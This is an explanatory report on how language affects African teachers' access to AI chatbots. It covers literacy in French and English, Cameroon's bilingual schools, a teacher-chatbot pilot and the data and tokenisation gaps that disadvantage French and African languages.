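# Language and fair access to generative AI for English- and French-speaking users in Africa

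## Official languages, home languages and AI language tools in Africa

Many people in Africa use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI in English or French, the languages of government and school across much of the continent. Most of these users learned that language in a classroom rather than at home. The language of interaction, in which a person writes to a tool and receives its answers, can affect how comfortable the person feels, how good the answers are, what they cost, and whether the person keeps using the tool. These effects are unusually easy to see in Cameroon, because English and French have equal legal status there and teachers work in both.

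A hypothetical primary school teacher in Yaoundé, Cameroon, grew up speaking Ewondo, learned French at school, and now teaches in French, the language she trained in. Someone offers her a training chatbot of the general kind that Cameroonian teachers have tried in a pilot, but it works in English. She studied English as a school subject, so she can probably understand a short answer about teaching fractions. She would find it much harder to explain in English why half of her class got an exercise wrong, and then to judge whether the chatbot's advice makes sense. The chatbot may therefore be of little use to her, even though it opens on her phone and works as its designers intended.

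### How English and French became the languages of school

In what is now Cameroon, missionaries gave some of the first lessons in local languages such as Duala, Bassaa, Bulu and Ewondo. France and Britain divided the former German colony between them after the First World War. From the 1920s their administrations, above all the French one, spread schooling in their own languages only. The French part became independent in 1960, the southern part of the British territory joined it in 1961, and the new state kept both French and English.

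The effect of this change was still visible in the country's 2005 census. Only 5.6% of people aged 12 and over said they could read and write a Cameroonian language. The share was 16.8% among those aged 55 to 59 and about 0.1% among those aged 25 to 29. Unlike older people, most of those who went to school after independence had not encountered these languages in writing.

The details differ elsewhere, but the pattern is similar. New governments inherited officials, textbooks and examinations in the colonial language, and choosing one local language over the others risked favouring one group. Schools then spread the colonial language. According to *La Langue française dans le monde* (2026), by the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie (OIF), a body of 90 states and governments, the number of French speakers in sub-Saharan Africa rose from about 78 million in 2010 to 139 million in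 2025 because of population growth and school systems that teach in French. In Université Laval's *Trois questions sur la francophonie en pleine transformation* (2026), Richard Marcoux, the sociologist whose research centre produces most of the underlying estimates, credits the spread of French mainly to African schools.

The language people learn at school does not always become the one they speak at home. Bougma and Marcoux (2022), in *La langue française à géométrie variable dans les villes d'Afrique*, drew on surveys from nearly twenty African cities. In Dakar, Bamako and Ouagadougou, one African language (Wolof, Bambara and Mooré respectively) dominates both home and work, and people rate their own French as weak. Abidjan, Douala and Libreville have no such majority language, and French has moved into the home there. Kinshasa residents report very good French but still mostly speak Lingala.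 The term "second language" therefore covers quite different uses of French, and it may no longer fit some families in Douala, Cameroon's largest city.

### Who can read French, and who can read English

The OIF counts anyone who can communicate in French, at any level, as a French speaker, but for most of Africa the count relies on people reporting that they can read and write French. Marcoux, Richard and Wolff (2024) give the sources for each country in *Estimation des populations francophones dans le monde en 2024*. The table shows their estimates of the share of French speakers among people aged ten and over next to the OIF figures for 2025, which divide the number of French speakers aged ten and over by the whole population, including small children.

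| Country | Source of the estimate | French readers among people aged 10 and over | French speakers in the whole population, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabon | 2017 survey | 88.9% | 66% |
| DR Congo | 2013–14 survey | 76.0% | 51% |
| Cameroon | 2005 census | 58.0% | 41% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2021 census | 51.0% | 36% |
| Senegal | 2023 census | 37.5% | 28% |
| Mali | 2022 census | 29.6% | 20% |
| Niger | 2012 census | 20.1% | 13% |
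| Rwanda | 2022 census | 8.2% (aged 15 and over) | 5% |

French is, or was until recently, an official language in every country in the table, yet in half of them most people over ten cannot read it. A different school policy can lead to higher literacy, as in Rwanda, where 78.3% of people aged 15 and over read and write Kinyarwanda, the national language. Senegal may be moving in that direction. Marcoux and colleagues report that between its 2013 and 2023 censuses, the share of people who read and write Wolof rose from 2.0% to 14.9%, while the share for French hardly changed.

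Some of these figures rely on old data. The Cameroonian figure is based on the 2005 census, in which 57.6% of people aged 12 and over said they could read and write French. The researchers assumed that children of 10 and 11 did about as well as those of 12 to 14, which gave 58.0% for everyone aged 10 and over. They applied that two-decade-old rate to the United Nations' population estimate for 2024 and arrived at 12 million French readers, or 41% of the population. If schooling has spread since 2005, the true share is probably higher. Better data may be available soon. Cameroon Tribune's *Population, Agropastoral Census* (2026) reported that enumerators finished a new national count on 15 September 2026 and that the census bureau expected preliminary results within five months.

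English speakers are harder to count, because the OIF counts only French speakers and census questions often don't measure English separately. Cameroon's 1987 census put readers of English and readers of French into a single category. The Gambia, where English is the official language, asked in 2003 and 2013 only whether people could read and write in any language. For Cameroon, the Government of Canada's *Francophone Immigration* page puts English speakers at 25.2%, close to the 24.1% of people aged 12 and over who said in the 2005 census that they could speak it. The same census also provides a minimum for reading. Among people aged 12 and over, 71.2% could read and write at least one of the two official languages and 57.6% could read French, so the remaining 13.6% could read only English. The full share of English readers also includes people who could read both languages, but their number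 cannot be calculated from these totals.

None of these figures measures how easily people use a language. Someone who can get through a short notice in French counts the same as someone who writes reports in it, and using a chatbot takes something closer to the second skill. The percentages are best read as upper limits on the share of people who could work comfortably with a text-based tool in that language.

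### Two school systems in one country

Sosso (2020) points out in *Equality Beyond Translation* that Cameroon and Canada are the only countries whose sole official languages are English and French. Cameroon's constitution gives the two languages equal status. *Dynamique des langues nationales et officielles au Cameroun de 1987 à 2005*, by Tanang, Mimche and Efon, traces the present wording to the 1996 revision. Eight of the country's ten regions are mainly Francophone, and two, the North West and the South West, are mainly Anglophone. These terms refer to the main language of school and administration and do not imply that people speak it natively. In the 2005 census, 90.5% of people in the Centre region, which includes Yaoundé, said they spoke French. In the North West, 15.0% said they spoke French and 67.3% said they spoke English.

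Cameroon's schools are also divided by language. A 1998 education law recognises an Anglophone and a Francophone sub-system, each with its own examinations and certificates. Pupils in the Anglophone sub-system work towards the First School Leaving Certificate and later the General Certificate of Education, on a British model. Those in the Francophone sub-system sit the Certificat d'études primaires and, years later, the baccalauréat. Translation alone is therefore not enough for a teaching tool, because exam advice in perfect French may still concern an examination that the class won't take.

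Language in schools is also a painful political matter in Cameroon. In 2016 teachers in the Anglophone regions complained that the state was sending them Francophone colleagues who taught in French or in Cameroon Pidgin English, a widely spoken English-based language. Lawyers complained of judges who tried cases in French without interpreters. The dispute grew into an armed conflict that, according to 2019 figures that Sosso cites, had killed more than 1,500 people and displaced over half a million. Sosso treats the failure to make English and French equal in practice as the most visible cause, though not the only one. The government is still working on this problem. Emmanuel (2025), in *Bilingualism In Schools*, describes a mission by the national commission on bilingualism to Bamenda, the main city of the North West, to gather proposals for more effective use of both languages from nursery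 school upwards. People here are unlikely to see an English-only tool in a Francophone school, or a French-only tool in an Anglophone one, as just a technical limitation.

Besides its two official languages, Cameroon has home languages, which people grow up speaking. Counts of these range from about 250 to more than 280. Most schools do not teach people to read them, so voluntary groups do most of this teaching. Cameroon Tribune's *From Literacy To Empowerment* describes one such group, the Bible-translation organisation CABTAL, which ran 512 classes in 2025 for 18,319 learners, of whom 4,007 completed the course. These numbers are small for a country of nearly 30 million people.

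### What a language model is, and why some languages have more "resources"

Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large amounts of text until they can continue a piece of writing or answer a question plausibly. Software first splits a sentence into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes as single units. A common English word such as "teacher" is often one token, while a word that is rare in the training text tends to be split into several. The model uses all the tokens so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so the same question can cost more in one language than in another.

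A language is called high-resource if there is a lot of digital text from which a model can learn, as with English and French, and low-resource if there is little, as with Wolof and Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. The amount of text is one of several reasons models work better in some languages than in others. The labels refer only to text, so a widely spoken language can be low-resource. Wolof is the everyday language of Dakar, a city of millions, but people there have mostly written in French.

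AI tools may also serve African speakers of French and English less well than they seem to. The French that Cameroonians speak borrows from home languages, English and Pidgin, and many people mix languages within a single message, which linguists call code-switching. Camfranglais, popular with young people in the cities, combines French, English and Cameroonian languages in the same sentence. A model may have been trained on vast amounts of French from Paris but very little of the French that people write to one another in Douala.

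### Reaching a tool, getting good answers, and benefiting

Researchers who study the digital divide, the gap between those who gain from digital technology and those who do not, usually distinguish three levels: access to the technology, skills and quality of use, and the results in people's lives. For AI language tools, this means asking whether a person can access a tool, whether it works well in their language, and whether they are better off for using it.

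Language can keep people from using AI tools even when they have a device, a connection and enough money. In 2005, nearly three in ten Cameroonians aged 12 and over could not read either official language, and a chatbot that works only in written English and French would exclude such people. In cities, 87.3% could read at least one of the two, compared with 53.8% in the countryside. The share was 76.9% among men and 65.8% among women. The share of people who said they could speak French, 57.7%, was almost the same as the share who said they could read it. If that still holds, a voice chatbot in French would reach few people whom a written one misses. Speech in home languages could reach many more of them, and it would have to be speech because so few people read those languages.

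Equal quality means that the same question, asked in two languages, gets equally accurate, clear and usable answers. The user's skill in each language matters as well as the model's. If the teacher in Yaoundé gets a slightly better answer in English but understands less of it, the English answer is worse for her. A test that scores only the model's output would miss this.

Benefit is the hardest of the three to establish, and heavy use does not prove it. A teacher may consult a chatbot every evening because it saves her an hour, because the training programme requires it, or because she has no colleague to ask, whether or not her lessons improve. A French version would give her a tool she can use and probably answers she can judge. To learn whether her pupils understand fractions better, someone would have to compare her class with others whose teachers did not use the chatbot.

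## What teachers in Cameroon and other African countries report about language

*Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (Cannanure, Yinkfu et al., 2026) describes a one-week pilot in September 2025 in which primary school teachers in Bertoua, a city in eastern Cameroon, tried a training chatbot with lessons in English. About 60% of the teachers were more comfortable in English and 40% in French. The pilot was small, but few other studies have asked African teachers which official language they are more comfortable in.

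### How the pilot worked

An international organisation that trains primary school teachers in several regions of Cameroon held the workshop. Fifty-five teachers from six private schools attended. Sessions were mainly in English, with live translation into French.

The teachers used a chatbot for about half an hour a day on WhatsApp, where most of them already exchanged messages every day. They chose a course from a menu, read a short lesson on a topic such as classroom management or learning through play, typed a reply to a question about their own classrooms and moved on. Unlike ChatGPT users, they could not ask open questions, and several wished they could.

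The organisation's staff used LLMs to draft explanations, examples and questions, and a facilitator checked the drafts before teachers saw them. The pilot therefore cannot show whether an LLM gives better answers in English or French, but it can show how teachers with different stronger languages fared with English lessons. The teachers also talked about the AI chatbots they already used.

The researchers compared the chatbot with an online form, which teachers filled in at the start of the week. The form was in both English and French and had fields for consent, personal details and 20 other questions. After the trial, 47 teachers, 39 of them women, completed a survey, mostly on paper. Two teachers from each school joined a group discussion, and a few weeks later the researchers interviewed 14 teachers.

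### What the teachers said about language

Cannanure and colleagues report that, of 48 teachers, 29 (60.4%) were more comfortable in English and 19 (39.6%) in French. These two groups make up the whole sample, so no teacher was counted as equally comfortable in both languages or most comfortable in a home language. The figures also describe comfort with a language in general, and a teacher who prefers to speak French may still prefer to read about teaching methods in English if she trained in English.

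Some French-speaking teachers could not follow the lessons. One interviewee, who teaches in English, recalled French-speaking colleagues who were "not understanding the English very well". This is the only direct quotation on the problem, and it comes from a colleague, not from a teacher who had the difficulty. In the survey, another teacher found the chatbot easy because they could understand its language. Teachers asked for versions in French and in the regional languages of their communities.

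All but one of the 48 teachers had used AI before the workshop. Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp and Facebook, was the main tool for 30 of them (62.5%), while eight (16.7%) preferred ChatGPT. Teachers said they liked Meta AI because it was already on their phones. Cannanure and colleagues do not report which language teachers used with these tools or whether they ever switched, so Meta AI's popularity does not show how well it serves people in French.

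Language probably matters more with an open chatbot than with a menu-based tool. Many teachers described rewording a question several times because the first answer was unclear or did not fit local conditions. They also worried that newcomers might trust an answer that looks correct but is wrong for their classroom. Rewording a question and spotting a poor answer are both harder in a language the teacher knows less well.

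### The ratings of the chatbot and the form

Teachers rated the chatbot somewhat higher than the form for usability (how easy it was to use). The ratings for learnability (how easy it was to learn) were close. The table adds a 95% interval for each difference, calculated from the averages and test results that Cannanure and colleagues report.

| Measure | Chatbot | Online form | Difference (95% interval) | p-value |
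|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 7.82 | 7.33 | 0.49 (0.01 to 0.97) | .046 |
| Learnability | 7.00 | 6.76 | 0.24 (−0.14 to 0.62) | .212 |
| Both combined | 7.41 | 7.03 | 0.38 (0.01 to 0.75) | .044 |

If teachers actually found the two tools equally usable, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one in 22 such trials (p = .046). The usability result barely meets the usual .05 threshold, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly a full point. The combined score is the average of the other two, so it adds little independent evidence. A common correction for running two separate tests would lower the threshold to .025, which the usability result would not meet.

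The form asked questions, while the chatbot taught lessons, and every teacher used the form first. Teachers might also have rated the chatbot higher because the lessons were more interesting, or because they were used to the workshop by then.

Teachers complained about language more often when discussing the form than the chatbot, even though the form was in both languages and the chatbot's lessons were not. Perhaps the form's wording was harder, or perhaps teachers could more easily ask a neighbour about a chatbot lesson. Separate ratings for English-speaking and French-speaking teachers would help to explain this, but Cannanure and colleagues give only the overall averages. The overall difference of 0.49 could, for example, have come from teachers more comfortable in English rating the chatbot one point higher than the form and those more comfortable in French rating it about 0.3 points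 lower.

### How far the language figures apply to other teachers

If the 48 teachers were a random sample of all Cameroonian primary school teachers, the 39.6% who were more comfortable in French would have a standard error of √(0.396 × 0.604 ÷ 48), or about 0.071. The margin of error would be 1.96 times that, about 14 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 26% and 53%. Even on this generous assumption, the pilot could not establish that most teachers prefer English.

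The real uncertainty is larger because the teachers came from only six schools. Cameroon's schools follow either an Anglophone or a Francophone system, so colleagues often teach in the same official language, and eight teachers from one school provide less information than eight from different schools. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people per school and ρ measures how alike people in the same school are, from 0 to 1. With eight teachers per school and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 4.5. The 48 teachers would then provide about as much information as 11 independently sampled teachers, and the range would widen to roughly 10% to 69%. One more French-speaking school at the workshop could have changed the result substantially.

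The teachers all worked at private schools and attended a programme run mainly in English in a mostly Francophone region. Teachers who struggle with English had less reason to attend, and schools that work in French had less reason to send their teachers. The share of teachers more comfortable in French is therefore probably higher across the region than among those who attended, and the margin of error does not account for this selection bias.

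The figures are still useful for describing this group. Around two in five of the teachers worked with lessons in their weaker official language, even though the programme had probably attracted people who were good at English. The mismatch would probably have been more common in a programme that drew on all the schools around Bertoua.

The reported numbers do not fully match. The survey covered 47 teachers, but the percentages are out of 48. The form had 40 users, but the statistical test appears to use 44 pairs of ratings. These differences are too small to change any conclusion, but they are a reason for caution about results as close to the significance threshold as .046.

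Four of the five authors have ties to Chatac.ai, a conversational AI start-up that collaborated on the pilot. Vikram Cannanure advises the company, Mati Amin is affiliated with it, and Bruno Yinkfu and Douglas Bryan belong to B2THEWORLD, which has a client relationship with it. The authors declare these ties and state that the ties did not influence the study. They are a reason to be careful with the favourable ratings, but less of a reason to doubt the complaint about English-only lessons, since it counts against the product.

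### Why message counts do not reveal a preference

An appendix to the paper lists how many messages each of the 14 interviewees sent to the chatbot. The four who teach in French sent 26, 73, 85 and 173, with a median of 79. The ten who teach in English sent between 15 and 238, with a median of 30. The French-speaking teachers seem at first to have been keener on the chatbot, or at least to have had no trouble with its English.

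Neither conclusion follows. The lessons came only in English, so teachers could not show a preference for French by choosing it. Each menu selection counted as a message, so a teacher who misread an instruction and had to go back could send more messages than one who went straight through. One of the four who teach in French complained that the chatbot kept returning her to the same point until she got past it, which may account for some of her 73 messages. Other teachers may have sent many messages because they enjoyed the lessons, had a good connection or wanted to finish every course.

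The groups are also very small, and the most active interviewee, with 238 messages, teaches in English. If teaching language had no connection with the number of messages, comparing the two groups' rankings would still show a gap this large about one time in six. A person may also be more comfortable in a language other than the one she teaches in. The researchers have message records for all 47 chatbot users and know which language the teachers preferred. They could learn more about ease of use by comparing unfinished lessons or repeated menu choices in the two language groups than from message totals.

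### Data costs, weak networks and unfamiliar answers

The Cameroonian teachers also described difficulties that a French version of the lessons would not have solved. They buy mobile data in advance, and they reported slow loading, interrupted sessions and lessons they could not finish when the signal was weak. One said the network was the only difficulty. Of the 48 teachers, 42 owned a smartphone, two shared one and four had no access to a phone.

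A text-only chatbot can keep data costs low. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, studied a WhatsApp chatbot that passed questions from teachers in Sierra Leone to an OpenAI model. They ran a sample of the same questions through the local version of Google and measured how much data a phone would need to load the results. The average web page took 2,499 kilobytes and the average chatbot answer took 0.80. At local prices, the data for a thousand web pages cost $2.41, while the data for a thousand chatbot answers would cost less than a tenth of a US cent. Including the cost of running the model, a thousand answers cost $0.30 in 2024. Videos of the kind the Cameroonian teachers valued would use far more data, and even a text-only chatbot needs a mobile signal.

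The Sierra Leonean chatbot worked only in English, the official language. Its designers instructed the model to use short, simple sentences that non-native English speakers could read. Among the teachers surveyed, 95% gave English as a main language at home, which is surprisingly high for a country where the common spoken language is Krio, an English-based creole. Some teachers may have counted Krio as English. Björkegren and colleagues did not compare English with another language, and they leave open how such tools should serve speakers of other languages.

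An answer in clear English can still use a term in a different sense from the one the teacher intended. One Cameroonian interviewee looked up "inclusive education" expecting material about children with disabilities. The tool concentrated on issues such as transgender inclusion, and she felt that it was imposing another culture. Translating the answer into French would not have solved the problem. Asking specifically about children with disabilities probably would have, but a teacher first has to notice the difference in meaning.

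Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands*, offer a way to sort such problems by how much work they cause. They interviewed 30 schoolteachers who often use generative AI, ten each in South Africa, Taiwan and the United States. Some tasks, such as drafting a message to parents, needed only small edits. Others took repeated prompting, for example when test questions were too hard or too easy, or when the model treated local culture so vaguely that teachers had to add their own knowledge. In the hardest cases, nothing the teachers did was enough, because the model had no knowledge of the local language or tradition, or because the company's rules blocked the request. The Cameroonian teacher's problem would probably fall in the middle group, while a request for material in a regional language that the model hardly knows would fall in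 the last.

Xiao and colleagues did not measure which language teachers prefer. They also interviewed only frequent users, so a South African teacher who had given up on AI because it worked badly in her language would not appear in the study. Such interviews can show that a barrier exists and how teachers deal with it, but not how many teachers it affects.

Complaints about foreign answers come up elsewhere too. In Daily Maverick's *Beyond the AI hype to what's really happening inside Africa's classrooms*, the leader of a study for the Global Campaign for Education, an advocacy network, reports that young Africans called AI models "Westernised and colonialised". The study included focus groups with nearly 200 young people and surveys of teachers in more than 27 countries, though the article doesn't give the number of teachers. Participants wanted tools in their mother tongues, but more than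 85% of respondents named the digital divide, above all the lack of electricity or internet, as the main barrier. The article is an opinion piece that argues for public investment in African AI. In *Perceived Effectiveness of WhatsApp Meta AI as an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026), Nigerian university students had trouble with their connections and with answers on culturally specific topics from Meta AI, the assistant most of the Bertoua teachers used.

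### A French-language chatbot in Côte d'Ivoire

Cannanure, Ngoon and colleagues had earlier tested a chatbot that worked in French, the language of the schools, with teachers in rural Côte d'Ivoire (*Understanding the Longitudinal Impact of a Chatbot to Facilitate a Virtual Community*, 2024). The teachers used it on Facebook Messenger during the 2021–22 school year, and it supported a new method for teaching basic French and maths. They could open menus, download manuals and ask questions. If the answer was not in the chatbot's database, a member of staff wrote one. In one of the two regions, teachers could also read and share stories with each other.

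Of the 518 teachers and school directors in the programme, 313 used the chatbot. In interviews they mentioned poor internet, old phones and their own inexperience with smartphones. Some had to travel more than an hour to get a connection. Others already had the manuals or preferred to ask colleagues in WhatsApp groups. Some mobile networks offered Facebook and Messenger for free, but some teachers still paid for data to use WhatsApp, where their colleagues were.

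Language does not appear among the main obstacles in this study. This may be partly because the tool and the schools both used French, but the researchers did not ask which language teachers preferred, and there was no version in another language to compare. Teachers in an earlier trial had found it hard to read all the text, so the team shortened the menus and added emojis. The difficulty could have come from reading French, from reading on a small screen or from both. Teachers also often made mistakes when they typed long stories on their phones, and the staff member who checked the stories asked for a way to edit them. In *Applying Think-Aloud in ICTD* (2025), Cannanure, Wolf and colleagues from the same team asked 20 rural Ivorian teachers to voice their thoughts while they used a chatbot, but the aim was to find problems with the design.

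Of the 146 questions from Ivorian teachers that the researchers sorted by topic, 17 were about French activities and five about maths activities, although teachers were supposed to teach both every day. French may have been harder to teach, or the French manual may have been less clear, but the counts don't show which.

### What other studies of teachers measured

A project in Senegal started from the view that many teachers need better French. *Using AI to improve language learning in Senegal*, from the French development agency (AFD), describes Karibu, a language-learning app by Libraries Without Borders. The app uses an LLM to write exercises suited to each teacher's level and interests and to comment on the teacher's writing. Thirty primary school teachers in Dakar and Thiès were to try it in February and March 2025. French is the official language of Senegalese schools but not the mother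 tongue of most teachers, and AFD cites a study that found most of them speak other languages in class. The project therefore tries to improve teachers' command of the tool's language, whereas the teachers in Bertoua asked for a tool adapted to their own. Libraries Without Borders was also considering versions in local languages. AFD's account gives no results and no figures on which language the teachers would choose for an AI tool.

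For *French Teachers' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Adetuyi-Olu-Francis (2025) surveyed and interviewed 60 secondary school teachers of French in Lagos. Four of them (6.7%) used AI chatbots often or very often, while 68.3% used Google Translate that often. They rated limited access to computers and the internet as the most serious barrier, at 4.85 out of 5. Because these teachers work in both English and French, they would be well placed to compare the quality of chatbots in the two languages. However, the reported results cover how often they use tools and what stops them, not which language they prefer.

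The low figure from Lagos is compatible with the Global Campaign for Education's finding that more than 70% of surveyed teachers use generative tools, and with the Bertoua pilot, where all but one had tried AI. The Lagos figure covers only frequent use, so a teacher who tried Meta AI once on WhatsApp would count in Bertoua but not in Lagos. Also, none of these groups was a random sample of a country's teachers.

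*Bilingual primary school teachers' engagement with artificial intelligence for language acquisition* (Singh, 2026) reports on surveys and interviews with ten bilingual teachers in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The teachers used ChatGPT, Google Translate and the language app Duolingo, and believed these tools made pupils more motivated and confident. They reported poor connections, power cuts, a lack of training and too little culturally suitable material. Singh studied AI as a way to teach children languages and did not establish which language the teachers themselves prefer to work in.

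Surveys by French-speaking researchers have so far focused on use and attitudes. In *IA générative et sentiment d'auto-efficacité des enseignants du supérieur*, Fasse Mbouya (2025) surveyed 30 lecturers at a technical teacher-training college in Douala on how generative AI affects their confidence in their teaching. In *Monitoring Systems and Teacher Professionalization*, 72% of 50 secondary and university teachers in Cameroon's Centre, Littoral and West regions reported a need for AI tools. All three regions are mainly Francophone, so this study reaches people whom the Bertoua pilot probably missed, but it does not show which language they need the tools in. Chalabi (2026) surveyed 46 university teachers of French in Algeria and found that more than half used generative AI, chiefly ChatGPT, to look for material when preparing classes. These teachers are specialists in French, and their ease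 with a chatbot in that language would not carry over to a primary school teacher in Cameroon.

Of these studies, only the one in Bertoua reports how many teachers are more comfortable in English and how many in French, but the teachers did not use the same tool in both languages. In a simple experiment, each teacher could use the English version for some lessons and the French version for others, in random order. The experiment could measure how much teachers understood, how long they took, and which version they picked when free to choose.

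A survey that asked only which language people use with AI would miss why they use it. In *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026), a study of university students outside Africa, several Mongolian students said that they got better answers in English or Korean than in Mongolian, and one mainly used English for that reason. A Cameroonian teacher who writes to Meta AI in English might do so because she likes English, because the answers seem better or because her training materials are in English. To tell these cases apart, a survey would have to ask which language she would choose if the answers were equally good in English and French.

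## Why a language model works better in some languages than in others

People who say that a chatbot answers better in English than in their own language may be right. The difference can come from the text a model learns from, the way software cuts that text into tokens, the model's internal calculations, and the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some of these disadvantages affect African languages almost exclusively, while others also affect French.

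### How much text each language has

Much of the text that developers use to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages and publishes them for free. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of these pages with its share of the world's speakers. English has 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, while French has 4.4% of the pages and 3.8% of the speakers. French is therefore about as common in these pages as its share of speakers would suggest, and English is more than twice as common.

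African languages have a much smaller share of web text than English or French. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put Swahili at 0.01% of Common Crawl. More than 100 million people speak Swahili, over 1% of the world's population, so its share of pages is roughly a hundredth of its share of speakers. Common Crawl has several hundred French pages and several thousand English pages for every Swahili page. Some researchers call a language low-resource if its share is below 0.1%, which would include Swahili. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) points out that others class Swahili as mid-resource because researchers have built more datasets for it than for a language such as Hausa.

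These shares are rough. Common Crawl assigns each page to the main language its software detects, so a page that mixes French with Ewondo would probably count as French. The software recognises only 160 languages, while Africa alone has about 2,000, so most African languages cannot appear in the statistics.

Developers usually clean such data before training. FineWeb2 is a large collection of cleaned web text in languages other than English. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that 332 million of its more than 4 billion documents, about 7%, are in French. All African languages together make up less than 0.5%, so French has at least 14 times as many documents. Among the African languages, Moroccan Arabic and Afrikaans have more text than Swahili. FineWeb2 has about 2.5 billion tokens of Afrikaans, 1.05 billion of Swahili and 90 million of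 Yoruba, according to *AfriqueLLM* (2026), a project that gave existing models further training in African languages. To give Yoruba nearly the same weight as French in training, the team combined three collections and repeated the text several times. Repeating text helps a model learn the patterns of a language but adds no new facts.

The text that exists can also be hard to learn from. Yoruba marks tones with accents and some sounds with dots under the letters, but people often leave these out online. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) gives the example of *ede*, which without its marks could mean "language", "crayfish", "trap" or a town in Nigeria. A model can often work out the meaning from the rest of the sentence, but it needs more examples to learn how, and there is little Yoruba text.

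Developers support few African languages. Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 models in *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* and found that together they supported 41 African languages. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy were supported consistently, and more than 98% of the continent's languages had no support.

### How language policy shaped the text

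People publish web pages in a language only if they can write it and have a reason to. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin et al., 2025) traces the shortage of African text to the decision of most African states to govern in a foreign language. Nigeria governs in English and recognises three of its 512 indigenous languages, at regional level only. Newspapers and government offices publish mainly in English, French or Portuguese. Schools that teach in an African language mostly do so in the first years, before pupils write much. Even formal recognition may change little. Swahili is an official language of the African Union, but the organisation still publishes its website and documents in English and French.

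The same process explains why Cameroon produces so little text in its own languages. Few people there can write one of them, so hardly anyone could have written a news article or a Wikipedia entry in Ewondo, and those who write in French or English add to the text in those languages instead. Radio and television use African languages, but a program that collects web pages gets no text from a broadcast. People can write as they like on social media, but Adebara and colleagues note that many African languages lack keyboards and spell checkers, which encourages people to mix them with English or French.

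It is harder to say how much of the shortage is due to policy. According to *AfrIFact* (2026), Swahili has 71 to 106 million speakers and 2,400 megabytes of text in MADLAD-400, another web collection, while Hausa has 77 million speakers and 630 megabytes. This fits the policy explanation, because Tanzania uses Swahili in government, while most Hausa speakers live in Nigeria, where the government uses English. Amharic fits less well, because it has long been the language of government in Ethiopia but has 509 megabytes for 57 million speakers, about as much per person as Hausa. The comparison is rough, since one Amharic character usually stands for a whole syllable, but it suggests that income, internet access and publishing habits matter too. Adebara and colleagues show that policy, data and model performance are associated across languages, but they do not separate the effect of policy from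 these other influences.

In 2024 Common Crawl, which says its data has always leaned towards English, began asking speakers of other languages to send addresses of websites its software had missed. This can add text that people have already published, but it can't supply text that people never wrote because schools didn't teach them to write their language.

French benefited from the policies that held African languages back, and a large amount of text exists in French, though much less than in English. The published shares don't show how much of the French in a model's training data came from Africa, because they are broken down by the language of each page and not by its country.

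### What it costs to split a language into tokens

Before training a model, developers build its tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. A common method starts with single bytes, the units computers use to store text, and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often in a sample. It stops at a fixed number of tokens, usually between 100,000 and 260,000. Strings that are rare in the sample stay split, so OpenAI's tokenisers break the French word *canard* (duck) into "can" and "ard".

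The table shows one sentence in three languages, with dots between the tokens.

| Language | The sentence in tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| English | I · would · like · to · buy · a · train · ticket · to · Tokyo · , · please · . | 13 |
| French | Je · voud · rais · ach · eter · un · billet · de · train · pour · Tokyo · , · s · 'il · vous · pla · ît · . | 18 |
| Swahili | Ning · ep · enda · kun · unua · tik · eti · ya · tr · eni · ya · kwenda · Tokyo · , · taf · adhali · . | 17 |

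The English token count comes from a University of New Mexico teaching page and applies to GPT-5. The French and Swahili rows are illustrations. Their totals are calculated from average rates for the same tokeniser, which may split the text at different points from those shown.

Studies in 2023 showed that the same content could take up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, and that speakers of the languages that needed more tokens paid more for the same service. Companies have since built larger tokenisers, which have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens in 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. French needed between 31% more tokens than English (with the tokeniser of the French company Mistral) and 58% more (with Meta's Llama 3), with OpenAI at 36% and the latest Claude models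 at 45%. Wolof needed 62% to 79% more tokens than English on the six tokenisers that Serval could test directly, and more than French on all six.

French needs more tokens than English partly because of the language itself. The French translations were 18% longer in characters, and OpenAI's tokeniser used 15% more tokens per character, so French needed about 36% more tokens overall (1.18 × 1.15 ≈ 1.36). Developers can influence the number of tokens per character through the text they use to train the tokeniser. Serval trained small experimental tokenisers on different mixtures of French and English. With no French in the sample, French needed 81% to 83% more tokens than English. When French made up a quarter of the sample, it needed only 17% more. Adding still more French helped little and increased the number of tokens English needed. Serval's own tokeniser for French showed a similar trade-off.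 It used 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's on a final test of French texts, but about 30% more on Spanish and 38% more on German.

The writing system can matter more than the language. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 19 African languages on 11 tokenisers, and every language needed more tokens per word than English. On OpenAI's tokeniser, Hausa needed 1.35 times as many tokens per word as English, and Amharic, which has its own script, needed 7.36 times as many. Bambara needed about twice as many as English in the Latin alphabet, but 8.92 times as many in N'Ko, an alphabet created for Bambara and related languages, because the tokeniser broke nearly every N'Ko letter into bytes. With Google's Gemma 4, whose vocabulary covers the Amharic script better, the ratio for Amharic was 2.47.

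Somide treats these ratios as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning, but they compare tokens per word, and languages use different numbers of words. In the example above, the Swahili sentence has nine words and the English one has eleven, because *ningependa* alone means "I would like". The ratio for Swahili is 1.54, but the Swahili sentence uses only 1.3 times as many tokens as the English one (17 against 13). Somide's figures therefore probably overstate the cost for languages that express a lot in each word, such as Zulu. For Wolof, comparing tokens per word gives nearly the same ratio as comparing whole texts, 1.52 against 1.62.

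### The difference in price, speed and memory

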